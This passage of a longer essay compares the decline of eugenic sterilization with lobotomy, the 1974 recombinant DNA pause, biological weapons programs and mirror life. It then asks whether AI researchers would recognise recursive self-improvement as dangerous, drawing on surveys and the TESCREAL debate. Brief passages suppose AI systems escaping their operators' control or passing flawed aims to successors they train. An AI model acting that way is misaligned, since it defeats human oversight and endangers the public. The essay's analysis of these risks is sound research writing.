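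By the end of March 2026, the Japanese government had approved compensation for 857 victims and for the families of 342 others, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's *旧優生保護法補償金等支給法への対応状況について* (2026). These cases cover about one in twenty of the people Japan sterilized. The government had approved only 87 compensation payments for abortions. Many of those affected are elderly or disabled, and some may never have learned what the surgeons did to them. In February 2026, Hiroshima began writing to survivors it could identify from its own records. Claims close in January 2030.

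## Why some harmful or risky programs ended faster

Eugenic sterilization outlasted the science behind it by decades, but other programs ended much sooner after the first serious warnings. Lobotomy fell out of routine use in less than twenty years. Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, three years after a colleague first objected. The United States gave up biological weapons by presidential order in 1969. In 2024, a group of biologists warned against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, before anyone could make it.

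### Lobotomy

In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz had a surgeon drill holes in a patient's skull and inject alcohol into the white matter of the frontal lobes. Moniz believed that mental illness came from nerve connections that had become fixed and kept the same thoughts circulating, and that destroying those connections would relieve it. After twenty operations he reported that seven patients had recovered, seven had improved and six had not changed. He had followed most of them for only a few weeks.

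The first serious critic was José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied the early patients. He thought they came back diminished. In 1937 he called the theory "pure cerebral mythology", and stopped sending patients.

By then the neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts had taken the operation to the United States. In 1946 Freeman began operating through the eye socket, hammering a pick through the thin bone behind it. This took minutes and needed no surgeon, so Freeman could tour state hospitals and operate on many patients. Watts objected to the new method, and their partnership broke down. American doctors performed about 5,000 lobotomies in 1949, the year Moniz shared a Nobel Prize for the operation. The usual estimate of the total number performed in the United States is at least 40,000.

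Lobotomy had critics throughout these years. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested that the operation was popular because it made patients easier to look after, and added that "killing them makes their custodial care still easier". The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950 as contrary to the principles of humanity. The ban came during a political campaign to make medicine follow Ivan Pavlov's physiology, so it is hard to know how much medical objections influenced the decision.

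In 1952 two French psychiatrists reported that a new drug, chlorpromazine, calmed psychotic patients, and American regulators approved it in 1954. State hospitals then held more than half a million people, and their superintendents had used lobotomy to make the most disturbed patients manageable. Chlorpromazine, which some doctors praised as a "chemical lobotomy," did this more cheaply, and a doctor could stop giving it if it went badly.

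Chlorpromazine probably did more than the critics to end lobotomy in the United States. American hospitals kept performing the operation through seventeen years of criticism, and its use collapsed within a few years of the drug's arrival in 1954. Criticism may still have had some effect, since lobotomy is usually said to have peaked in 1949, but the national counts are too rough to show how far it had declined before the drug arrived. The Soviet ban shows that a government could stop the operation without a drug to replace it.

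Freeman kept performing lobotomies until 1967, when a patient died of a brain hemorrhage and the hospital withdrew his privileges. Surgeons still destroy small areas of brain tissue in a few patients with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that nothing else has helped. Hospitals also still wanted quieter wards after lobotomy declined. Many patients took chlorpromazine and similar drugs for years, and some developed involuntary movements that never went away.

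### Recombinant DNA

Around 1970 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiment.

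In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975.

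The participants decided to resume most of the work under rules. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and for riskier work they required strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that the meeting influenced the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research. The NIH issued them in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than scientists had feared.

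The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories had the skills and materials, and their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, and hardly any companies were involved. The pause also took only some months of work from them. Their restraint weakened once they were competing. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the clones.

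Asilomar shows how a research community can pause its work. It is poor evidence that a community can abandon a program, because everyone there expected to resume the research. The organizers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but allowed countries to develop them. The United States started its program during the Second World War. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist working for the government's arms control agency that summer, visited the program's center at Fort Detrick in Maryland. His hosts told him that germs would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought their low cost was the best reason to get rid of them, since a rich country with nuclear weapons gains nothing by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap alternative.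 From 1966 he helped organize scientists' petitions to President Lyndon Johnson, one of which gathered about 5,000 signatures.

In 1968 some 6,000 sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah. The cause was almost certainly nerve gas, but the deaths drew public attention to both chemical and biological weapons. The next year President Richard Nixon ordered a review, and on 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defense. His advisers had judged the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The military destroyed its biological stocks by 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center, which reused some of the buildings and gave some of the staff other work.

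The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally responsible for the treaty, and it expanded its own program at about the same time. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that new genetic techniques could produce better weapons. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make medicines. At its height, the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people.

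In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many foreign scientists thought this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered it ended in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The US State Department still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive program.

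A Soviet biologist who thought the work was wrong could not publish the objection, take it to another funder or lobby a legislature. Secrecy also kept both sides suspicious. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who left for the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can make the reverse forms, which last longer in the body because the enzymes that break down ordinary proteins don't work on them. Drug companies sell a few medicines that make use of this. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

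*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that scientists writing in *Science* in 1992 warned that a mirror organism would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Even so, in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams in California and at Yale to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European agencies supported related work.

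The same year, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophes, began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a dinner in February 2022 at which Esvelt told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, about his fears, hoping to hear that he was wrong, but Relman was troubled by them. According to The New York Times (2024), Open Philanthropy's staff then brought together researchers working on mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, with specialists in immunity, plants and evolution. The group spent weeks trying to show that the danger was not real but could not, and Adamala and her colleagues gave up their mirror-cell work.

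In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They wrote that most of them had at first been skeptical of the risks. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The body also usually has to cut a microbe's proteins into pieces to make antibodies, and mirror proteins resist being cut. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could still feed, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

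Adamala and colleagues also rejected the kind of compromise that had worked at Asilomar. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a chemical that exists only in the laboratory, but once the bacterium existed, others could remove the safeguard or copy the method. The benefits looked small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The group asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules themselves, but they wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

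Funders and institutions have mostly agreed that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Nearly a hundred experts reached that conclusion at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a leader in building synthetic cells, takes the same position in *Risks of mirror bacteria*. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder, announced in November 2025 that it would not support such research. The US health department now includes creating "mirror organisms" in its definition of dangerous research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and when Ireland wrote in February 2026, no major scientific body had adopted a moratorium. BBC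 Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to build a mirror bacterium.

The harder disagreement is about the steps toward a mirror cell. A cell makes its proteins with a ribosome, a complex machine of RNA and more than fifty proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful both for making drugs and for building a mirror cell. Zhu (2025), in *Nature*, is the best-known dissent from the call for limits. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. The group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and Zhu expects the simplified ribosome, still years away, to produce only small proteins. Zhu would decide on binding rules only after somebody assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts.

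This plan depends on a long gap between the first ordinary cell and the first mirror cell. Zhu thinks the gap would be long, because chemists would have to make every part of the mirror cell from scratch. Adamala and colleagues expect that once builders had the mirror parts, they could use the same method for both cells. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that drawing the line just short of disaster is too late, because somebody may cross it. Waiting would also let more laboratories and companies come to depend on the intermediate steps. Zhu's laboratory already depends on them, though this does not make Zhu's technical points wrong.

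Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), one expert said the threat deserved no concern because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. Speakers at the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* workshop (2026) noted a lack of significant evidence for assessing the threat, and one suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies paid for the early research, while philanthropies concerned with humanity's long-term survival have backed much of the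 recent alarm. Testing how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules would help settle the matter, and researchers can do this without building a mirror cell.

According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a summit in Singapore in September 2026 aimed for a ban on the mirror ribosome. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), which helped to organize the summit, had earlier proposed a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines. It warns that further progress could lower the cost and let more people try to create mirror life. For now, the cost is a barrier. The Congressional Research Service, citing the scientists' own estimate, says that creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort like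 the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. In November 2026, Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still put it 10 to 30 years away.

### Conditions for a fast exit

| Program | First serious warning | Exit | Main cause | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobotomy | 1937 | mid-1950s | a drug that did the same job | rare, targeted brain surgery |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | paused 1974, resumed 1975 | agreement among a few laboratories | nearly all the research, under rules |
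| Biological weapons, United States | 1966 | 1969 | presidential order | defensive research |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | 1972 (treaty) | 1992, officially | defections and the Soviet collapse | disputed |
| Mirror life | 1992 | 2024 | warning by would-be builders | research on mirror molecules |

A ready substitute helped in most of these cases, as long as it suited the people who used the program's results. Chlorpromazine gave superintendents calmer wards, nuclear weapons gave Nixon a deterrent, and chemical synthesis supplies the mirror molecules that drug companies want. The molecular biologists of 1974 had no substitute, but they expected to resume their experiments. A substitute can also move the harm elsewhere, as federally funded clinics may have done with sterilization in North Carolina.

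Young fields usually have few researchers and little money committed, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A few dozen laboratories could agree to a pause by letter in 1974, and a few mirror-cell teams could change course after some meetings. Lobotomy had spread through hundreds of hospitals, which could not have reached such an agreement. It also helped when one person or office could make the decision. Nixon could end the American biological weapons program with an order, while opponents of sterilization had to win over one state legislature after another.

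Visible harm mattered less than one might expect. Many lobotomy patients were plainly damaged, but they lived in institutions where few outsiders saw them, and their doctors counted quietness as improvement. The molecular biologists and the mirror-life group acted before anyone had been hurt. The dead sheep in Utah helped because reporters and members of Congress could ask about them, while Soviet officials could give whatever explanation they liked for the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

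Secrecy was the greatest obstacle, especially when a rival state was involved. The United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because it did not need them. Soviet leaders thought they needed theirs, and the treaty gave other governments no way to check compliance. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" and urges the United States to work with China from the start. The Congressional Research Service warns that a moratorium in one country could send its scientists to another.

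Three of these four cases are well known because somebody stopped, and choosing cases by their outcome makes whatever they share look like a cause. A fair test would need programs that had the same advantages and continued anyway, such as human gene editing. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to make heritable changes to babies' genes until the safety questions were settled. The community was small, and couples could already avoid most inherited diseases by testing embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in secret. In 2012 researchers working on a more transmissible bird flu virus stopped for what they said would be 60 days and resumed after about a year. Governments were still arguing over the same experiments more than a decade later.

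The opposite error is also possible, because a program that scientists dropped after one phone call about its dangers may have left no record. There are also too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed, especially since programs that are small, cheap or open tend to be all three. Mirror life cannot yet count as a success, because the people who renounced it in 2024 gave up something that nobody could have built by 2026 anyway.

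## Whether AI researchers would recognize a dangerous paradigm

The biologists who renounced mirror life in 2024 had not yet made any, whereas AI researchers would have to judge a paradigm that already works and that their salaries depend on. Companies build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, by large-scale training. They adjust the billions of numbers in a program called a neural network until it predicts text and other data well, then train it further by rewarding success at tasks such as writing code. More computing power and data have generally produced more capable systems. Nobody writes the rules the finished system follows, so its developers learn what it can do and tends to do mainly by testing it.

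### What critics call dangerous

Some critics think it is dangerous to keep building more capable general systems this way, because capability may grow faster than anyone's ability to control it. They worry most about companies handing AI research to AI. That could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

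Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and most of them imagined a similar path. AI tools would first speed up human researchers, then take over pieces of a project while people set the direction, and finally run complete cycles of research. By then, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove the humans. A flaw in one system's aims could then pass into the systems it trains, with fewer people and less time to check for it.

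Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI* that AI systems are already integral to research at the leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen across the industry". In September 2026 a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the time to act on it may be short (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Two months later the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic of racing toward it.

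A critic in 1925 could weaken the case for sterilization by showing that the science of eugenics was bad, but showing that AI systems work less well than their makers advertise weakens the case for fearing a loss of control. The people most alarmed about recursive self-improvement tend to think the research is succeeding.

### The opposing view

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations can change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They want a broad set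 of defenses against AI risks, with more attention to making society resilient, partly because they expect very capable models to be widely available.

Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt most of the forecasts about it. Most tests of AI systems as researchers use tasks whose success is easy to check, and the systems have improved rapidly on those tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

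Narayanan and Kapoor made the longer case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool, not something like a separate species. They did not mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. They trace the debate about superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes discussion. But I. J. Good was writing about an intelligence explosion thirty years earlier, and an idea's appearance in novels does not make it false.

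The argument about obstacles is stronger for benefits than for harms. A company must test a drug before selling it, but the need for regulatory approval would not delay a system that had escaped its operators' control. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that defenders can prepare too, which is why they stress resilience. The disagreement is then about whether the defenses would be ready in time, which depends on how fast AI research speeds up.

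### What researchers have said

Four studies since 2023 give some idea of what AI researchers believe. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the long-term risks of AI, surveyed authors from six leading conferences and journals. Among other things, it asked them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked a larger group about benefits, risks and worries. The other two studies are Field and colleagues' interviews and a survey reported by Sandle in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

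| Study | When | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 participants | chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | median of 5 percent |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 54 percent yes; 9 percent said the risks are greater |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 of the same authors | the one thing that worries them most | 3 percent named existential risk |
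| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 leading researchers | interviews about automating AI research | 20 named it among the most severe and urgent risks |
| Sandle | reported November 2026 | AI researchers | should frontier development slow or stop? | more than half in favor |

The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, think that AI will probably do more good than harm, and name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, about two thirds of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of them still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

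O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special access to the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey may have leaned toward alarm. The survey's own results give good reason to distrust its exact numbers. When AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When it asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, the date moved to 2116. Small changes in wording could presumably move the 5 percent estimate as well.

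However, asking people for their one top worry hides dangers they think unlikely but terrible. The 3 percent for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers. They put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under general safety, not existential risk (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). Adding their categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and safety gives at most 12 percent, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Even so, most respondents worried about something else, most often malicious use.

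The samples also differed. About 77 percent of the London respondents worked in universities or research organizations. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analyzed answers from 4,260, or about 4 percent, so the views of the rest are unknown. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some participants by searching for papers about recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations from earlier participants. People who have written about a danger are more likely to think it matters, although the team deliberately included contrarians.

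Their tally of 20 is also uncertain, because *Comprehension Audits* reads one of their charts as showing that only 14 of the 25 rated automated AI research a serious or primary risk. In their summary, 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this. One possible reason for these discrepancies is that the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort the transcripts for the charts, while Field identified the themes alone. By either count, a majority saw a serious risk, and only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

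Timing may matter as much as wording, because answers from 2024 are weak evidence of what the same researchers believe now. The London survey closed in July 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 475 members of a professional association for AI, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Since these surveys, AI has made striking progress, including in mathematics. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an October headline in *Le Monde* about OpenAI's latest results that quotes the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research".

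The majority that Sandle reports could therefore reflect a real change of mind, the choice of participants, or a question that grouped slowing with stopping. Someone who wants a few more months of testing and someone who wants a permanent ban would both count toward that majority, though they disagree about whether the paradigm should continue.

Some people inside the companies give estimates much higher than the median of 5 percent. Klainerman lists Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, at more than 10 percent within a decade, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the race. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These people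 chose to speak publicly, so their estimates do not show what a typical employee thinks. Other well-known researchers, such as Yann LeCun, put the risk close to zero.

O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that people closest to a technology are usually more uncertain about it than those one step removed. Field and colleagues, however, found in interviews that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former lab scientist attributed the labs' confidence to watching skeptics' predictions fail year after year. But the interviews also suggest other explanations. Researchers who expect automation tend to leave universities for the labs, and companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate what they can build. The interviews don't show how much of the labs' confidence comes from what their staff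 have seen.

### Where the comparison with eugenics fits

Academics told Field and colleagues about pressures much like those on American geneticists before 1925. One doctoral student said that colleagues who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at a frontier company thought that academics avoided the subject partly for fear of losing funding. Historians have suggested similar reasons why Thomas Hunt Morgan's generation kept their doubts about eugenics to private letters. But Morgan's colleagues suspected that Davenport was claiming too much, while a professor who worries privately about self-improving AI suspects that the companies' claims may be true.

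*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account that includes a meeting organized by the nonprofit FAR.AI, traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. It also describes some colleagues who now agree that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task but otherwise "seem to live their lives as before". A belief can change without much effect on conduct. Herbert Jennings, for example, declared the genetics behind mainline eugenics dead but still favored stopping people labeled feebleminded from having children.

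AI researchers depend on their field for money more than geneticists ever depended on eugenics. Most geneticists could drop eugenics and keep their jobs, but a scientist who rejected large-scale training could not stay long at a frontier company. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which means showing investors growth. But AI researchers also have a personal interest in recognizing the danger, because their own program could threaten their jobs, a risk few eugenicists ran. Six of the interviews included the fear that automation would take people's jobs or make them irrelevant, and a professor expected companies to need fewer researchers.

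Many of the people AI affects are also left out of the field's discussions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that a large majority of researchers worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, but only about one in a thousand named the public's lack of involvement as their greatest worry. Nearly a quarter of the written answers were about misuse, overuse or uncritical use, concerns that blame users rather than the technology or its makers. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. Many geneticists of the 1920s similarly left decisions about sterilization to legislators. The AI researchers did not all divide responsibility this way, since two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

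Secrecy could make outside criticism harder. Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. If that happens, independent scientists will not be able to check the companies' claims as David Heron checked Davenport's tables, which he could do because the Record Office had published its data.

### Where it breaks down

Leaders in AI have repeatedly said that their own work might be disastrous, whereas Davenport never told Congress that his office might ruin the country. In May 2023 many prominent scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a race at any cost looks "absurd" to anyone who understands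 the stakes. An Anthropic researcher resigned over the race that same week, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to control its pace. If recognizing a danger means saying publicly that it exists, much of the field has already recognized this one.

Some skeptics regard these warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. That could explain some executives' remarks, but it's a poor explanation for warnings from people who give up their jobs. Still, the warnings do not show that the field as a whole agrees. Even a well-founded warning from a company's chief scientist shows only that he sees a danger, and his company may continue the work anyway.

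The harms differ even more. Doctors had sterilized thousands of identifiable people by the time Carrie Buck's case reached the Supreme Court, and anyone could have asked them what the program did. Human extinction would leave no such evidence, and it can happen only once, so researchers can't estimate its frequency by counting past cases. They have to reason from models, tests of current systems and analogies, including eugenics. AI already causes harm, through fraud and misinformation for example, but people can object to these without thinking the whole paradigm is dangerous.

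The British psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold could test eugenic predictions by counting how many certified patients had a certified parent. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement allow some similar checks. Field and colleagues asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and 22 of the interviews contain answers or expected milestones. Participants mentioned AI systems that complete a 40-hour project unaided, write thousands of lines of correct code, or make human researchers ten times as productive. Any of these would be evidence that automated AI research is close, but not that it is dangerous, because a very fast research system might still do what its operators want.

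### Gebru and Torres's argument

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future.

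Gebru and Torres begin their argument with Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, two years before he became president of the Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists replaced control over reproduction with genetic engineering and other technologies that individuals could choose. From the 1990s, some of them and their allies began to hope for machines far more intelligent than people, and several founders and funders of AI companies came from these circles or drew on their ideas. Gebru and Torres think the old ranking of people by intelligence survived the change of method. One piece of evidence for this is that Microsoft researchers assessing OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 took a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that 52 scholars had signed in response to press coverage of *The Bell Curve*.

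Gebru and Torres also object to general AI on engineering grounds. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it has to carry, but a system that is supposed to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can show that it is safe for its purpose. They would prefer that developers build well-defined systems for particular tasks. They argue that warnings of extinction do not count as dissent, because people who promise utopia and people who fear an apocalypse both direct money and attention to the same project and away from people whom AI harms now.

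The writer Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the seven movements disagree too much for one label to be useful. For example, many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, think nobody should build such systems yet. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing form of transhumanism, had already compared the idea to a conspiracy theory. They pointed out that transhumanism has socialist and egalitarian ancestors too. The history of eugenics partly supports them, since J. B. S. Haldane, whom transhumanists also count as a forerunner, attacked the eugenics movement's class bias for decades.

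Questionable origins do not settle whether a research program is harmful. Biologists use Ronald Fisher's statistics without sharing his politics, and genetic counselors changed their purpose while keeping much of their method. The lineage also explains only part of the AI field. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money", a motive that is enough to explain large-scale training anywhere. An AI company also does not try to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, so it is not practicing eugenics in the ordinary sense, regardless of its founders' intellectual influences.

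Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they ask who sets the goal. A few founders and investors have decided that artificial general intelligence is worth building, and most of the people who will live with the results had no part in the decision. That would be a problem even if transhumanism had no historical link to eugenics. Their point about testing doesn't depend on that history either. Developers test general systems in many ways, but they cannot list every use in advance, so they can show that a system behaved well in the cases they tried but not that it is safe for every use.

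### Alarm as the mistake

The eugenicists can also be compared to the people who warn about AI. Many eugenicists, Fisher among them, sincerely believed they were averting a catastrophe. In *Buck v. Bell*, Oliver Wendell Holmes justified sterilization as a way to keep the country from "being swamped with incompetence". The believers included respected scientists who used equations and had philanthropic funding, and they thought the emergency justified giving the state new powers over people's bodies.

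Eugenicists were wrong that declining intelligence was an emergency. In 1932 researchers gave an intelligence test to nearly every eleven-year-old in Scotland. Another group repeated the test in 1947, largely to find out whether the larger families of low-scoring parents were bringing down the average, and found that it had risen slightly. Eugenicists could argue that better schooling or more practice with tests had hidden a genetic decline, but a decline that fifteen years of ordinary social change could hide did not justify emergency measures.

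The alarm about AI shares some features with eugenics. Philanthropists who worry about the distant future have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. Some of the best-known probabilities of catastrophe are personal estimates by people who already believed in the danger. The remedies could also do harm. Some participants in Field and colleagues' interviews thought enforcing limits on self-improving AI would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A mistaken halt could delay medicines, and people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

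Eugenicists asked the state to restrict poor and disabled people who had little say, whereas researchers who want to slow AI mostly ask it to restrict some of the richest companies in the world, often their own employers. These researchers may still be wrong, and rules that are hard for small competitors to meet could help those companies. But eugenicists found their theories easy to believe because the theories flattered their own class, while an engineer at Anthropic who calls for a slowdown is putting a large part of their own income at risk.

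A mistaken pause would also be easier to reverse than a sterilization, provided that governments did not build a lasting system of surveillance to enforce it. A mistaken decision to continue would be easier to reverse too if the skeptics are right, but could be impossible to correct if those who fear a loss of control are right. This is a reason to take even a small probability of losing control seriously. But eugenicists also argued that delay would do permanent damage to the race, so the strength of an argument from irreversible harm depends on the evidence that the harm is possible.

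The closest equivalent in AI to the Scottish survey may be Kapoor and colleagues' trial of AI agents as researchers, which they plan to repeat as the models improve. If expert reviewers keep rejecting the agents' papers while the agents get better at every task that is easier to check, the forecasts of runaway self-improvement will look weaker. If reviewers start accepting the papers, skeptics of those forecasts will lose one of their best pieces of evidence.

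## What it would take for AI researchers to leave it

Most AI researchers who warn that their own work could end in disaster have kept doing it. Experts can take years to act on a danger they recognize. The Carnegie Institution's reviewers called the Eugenics Record Office's files useless in 1935, but the institution kept paying for the office until the end of 1939.

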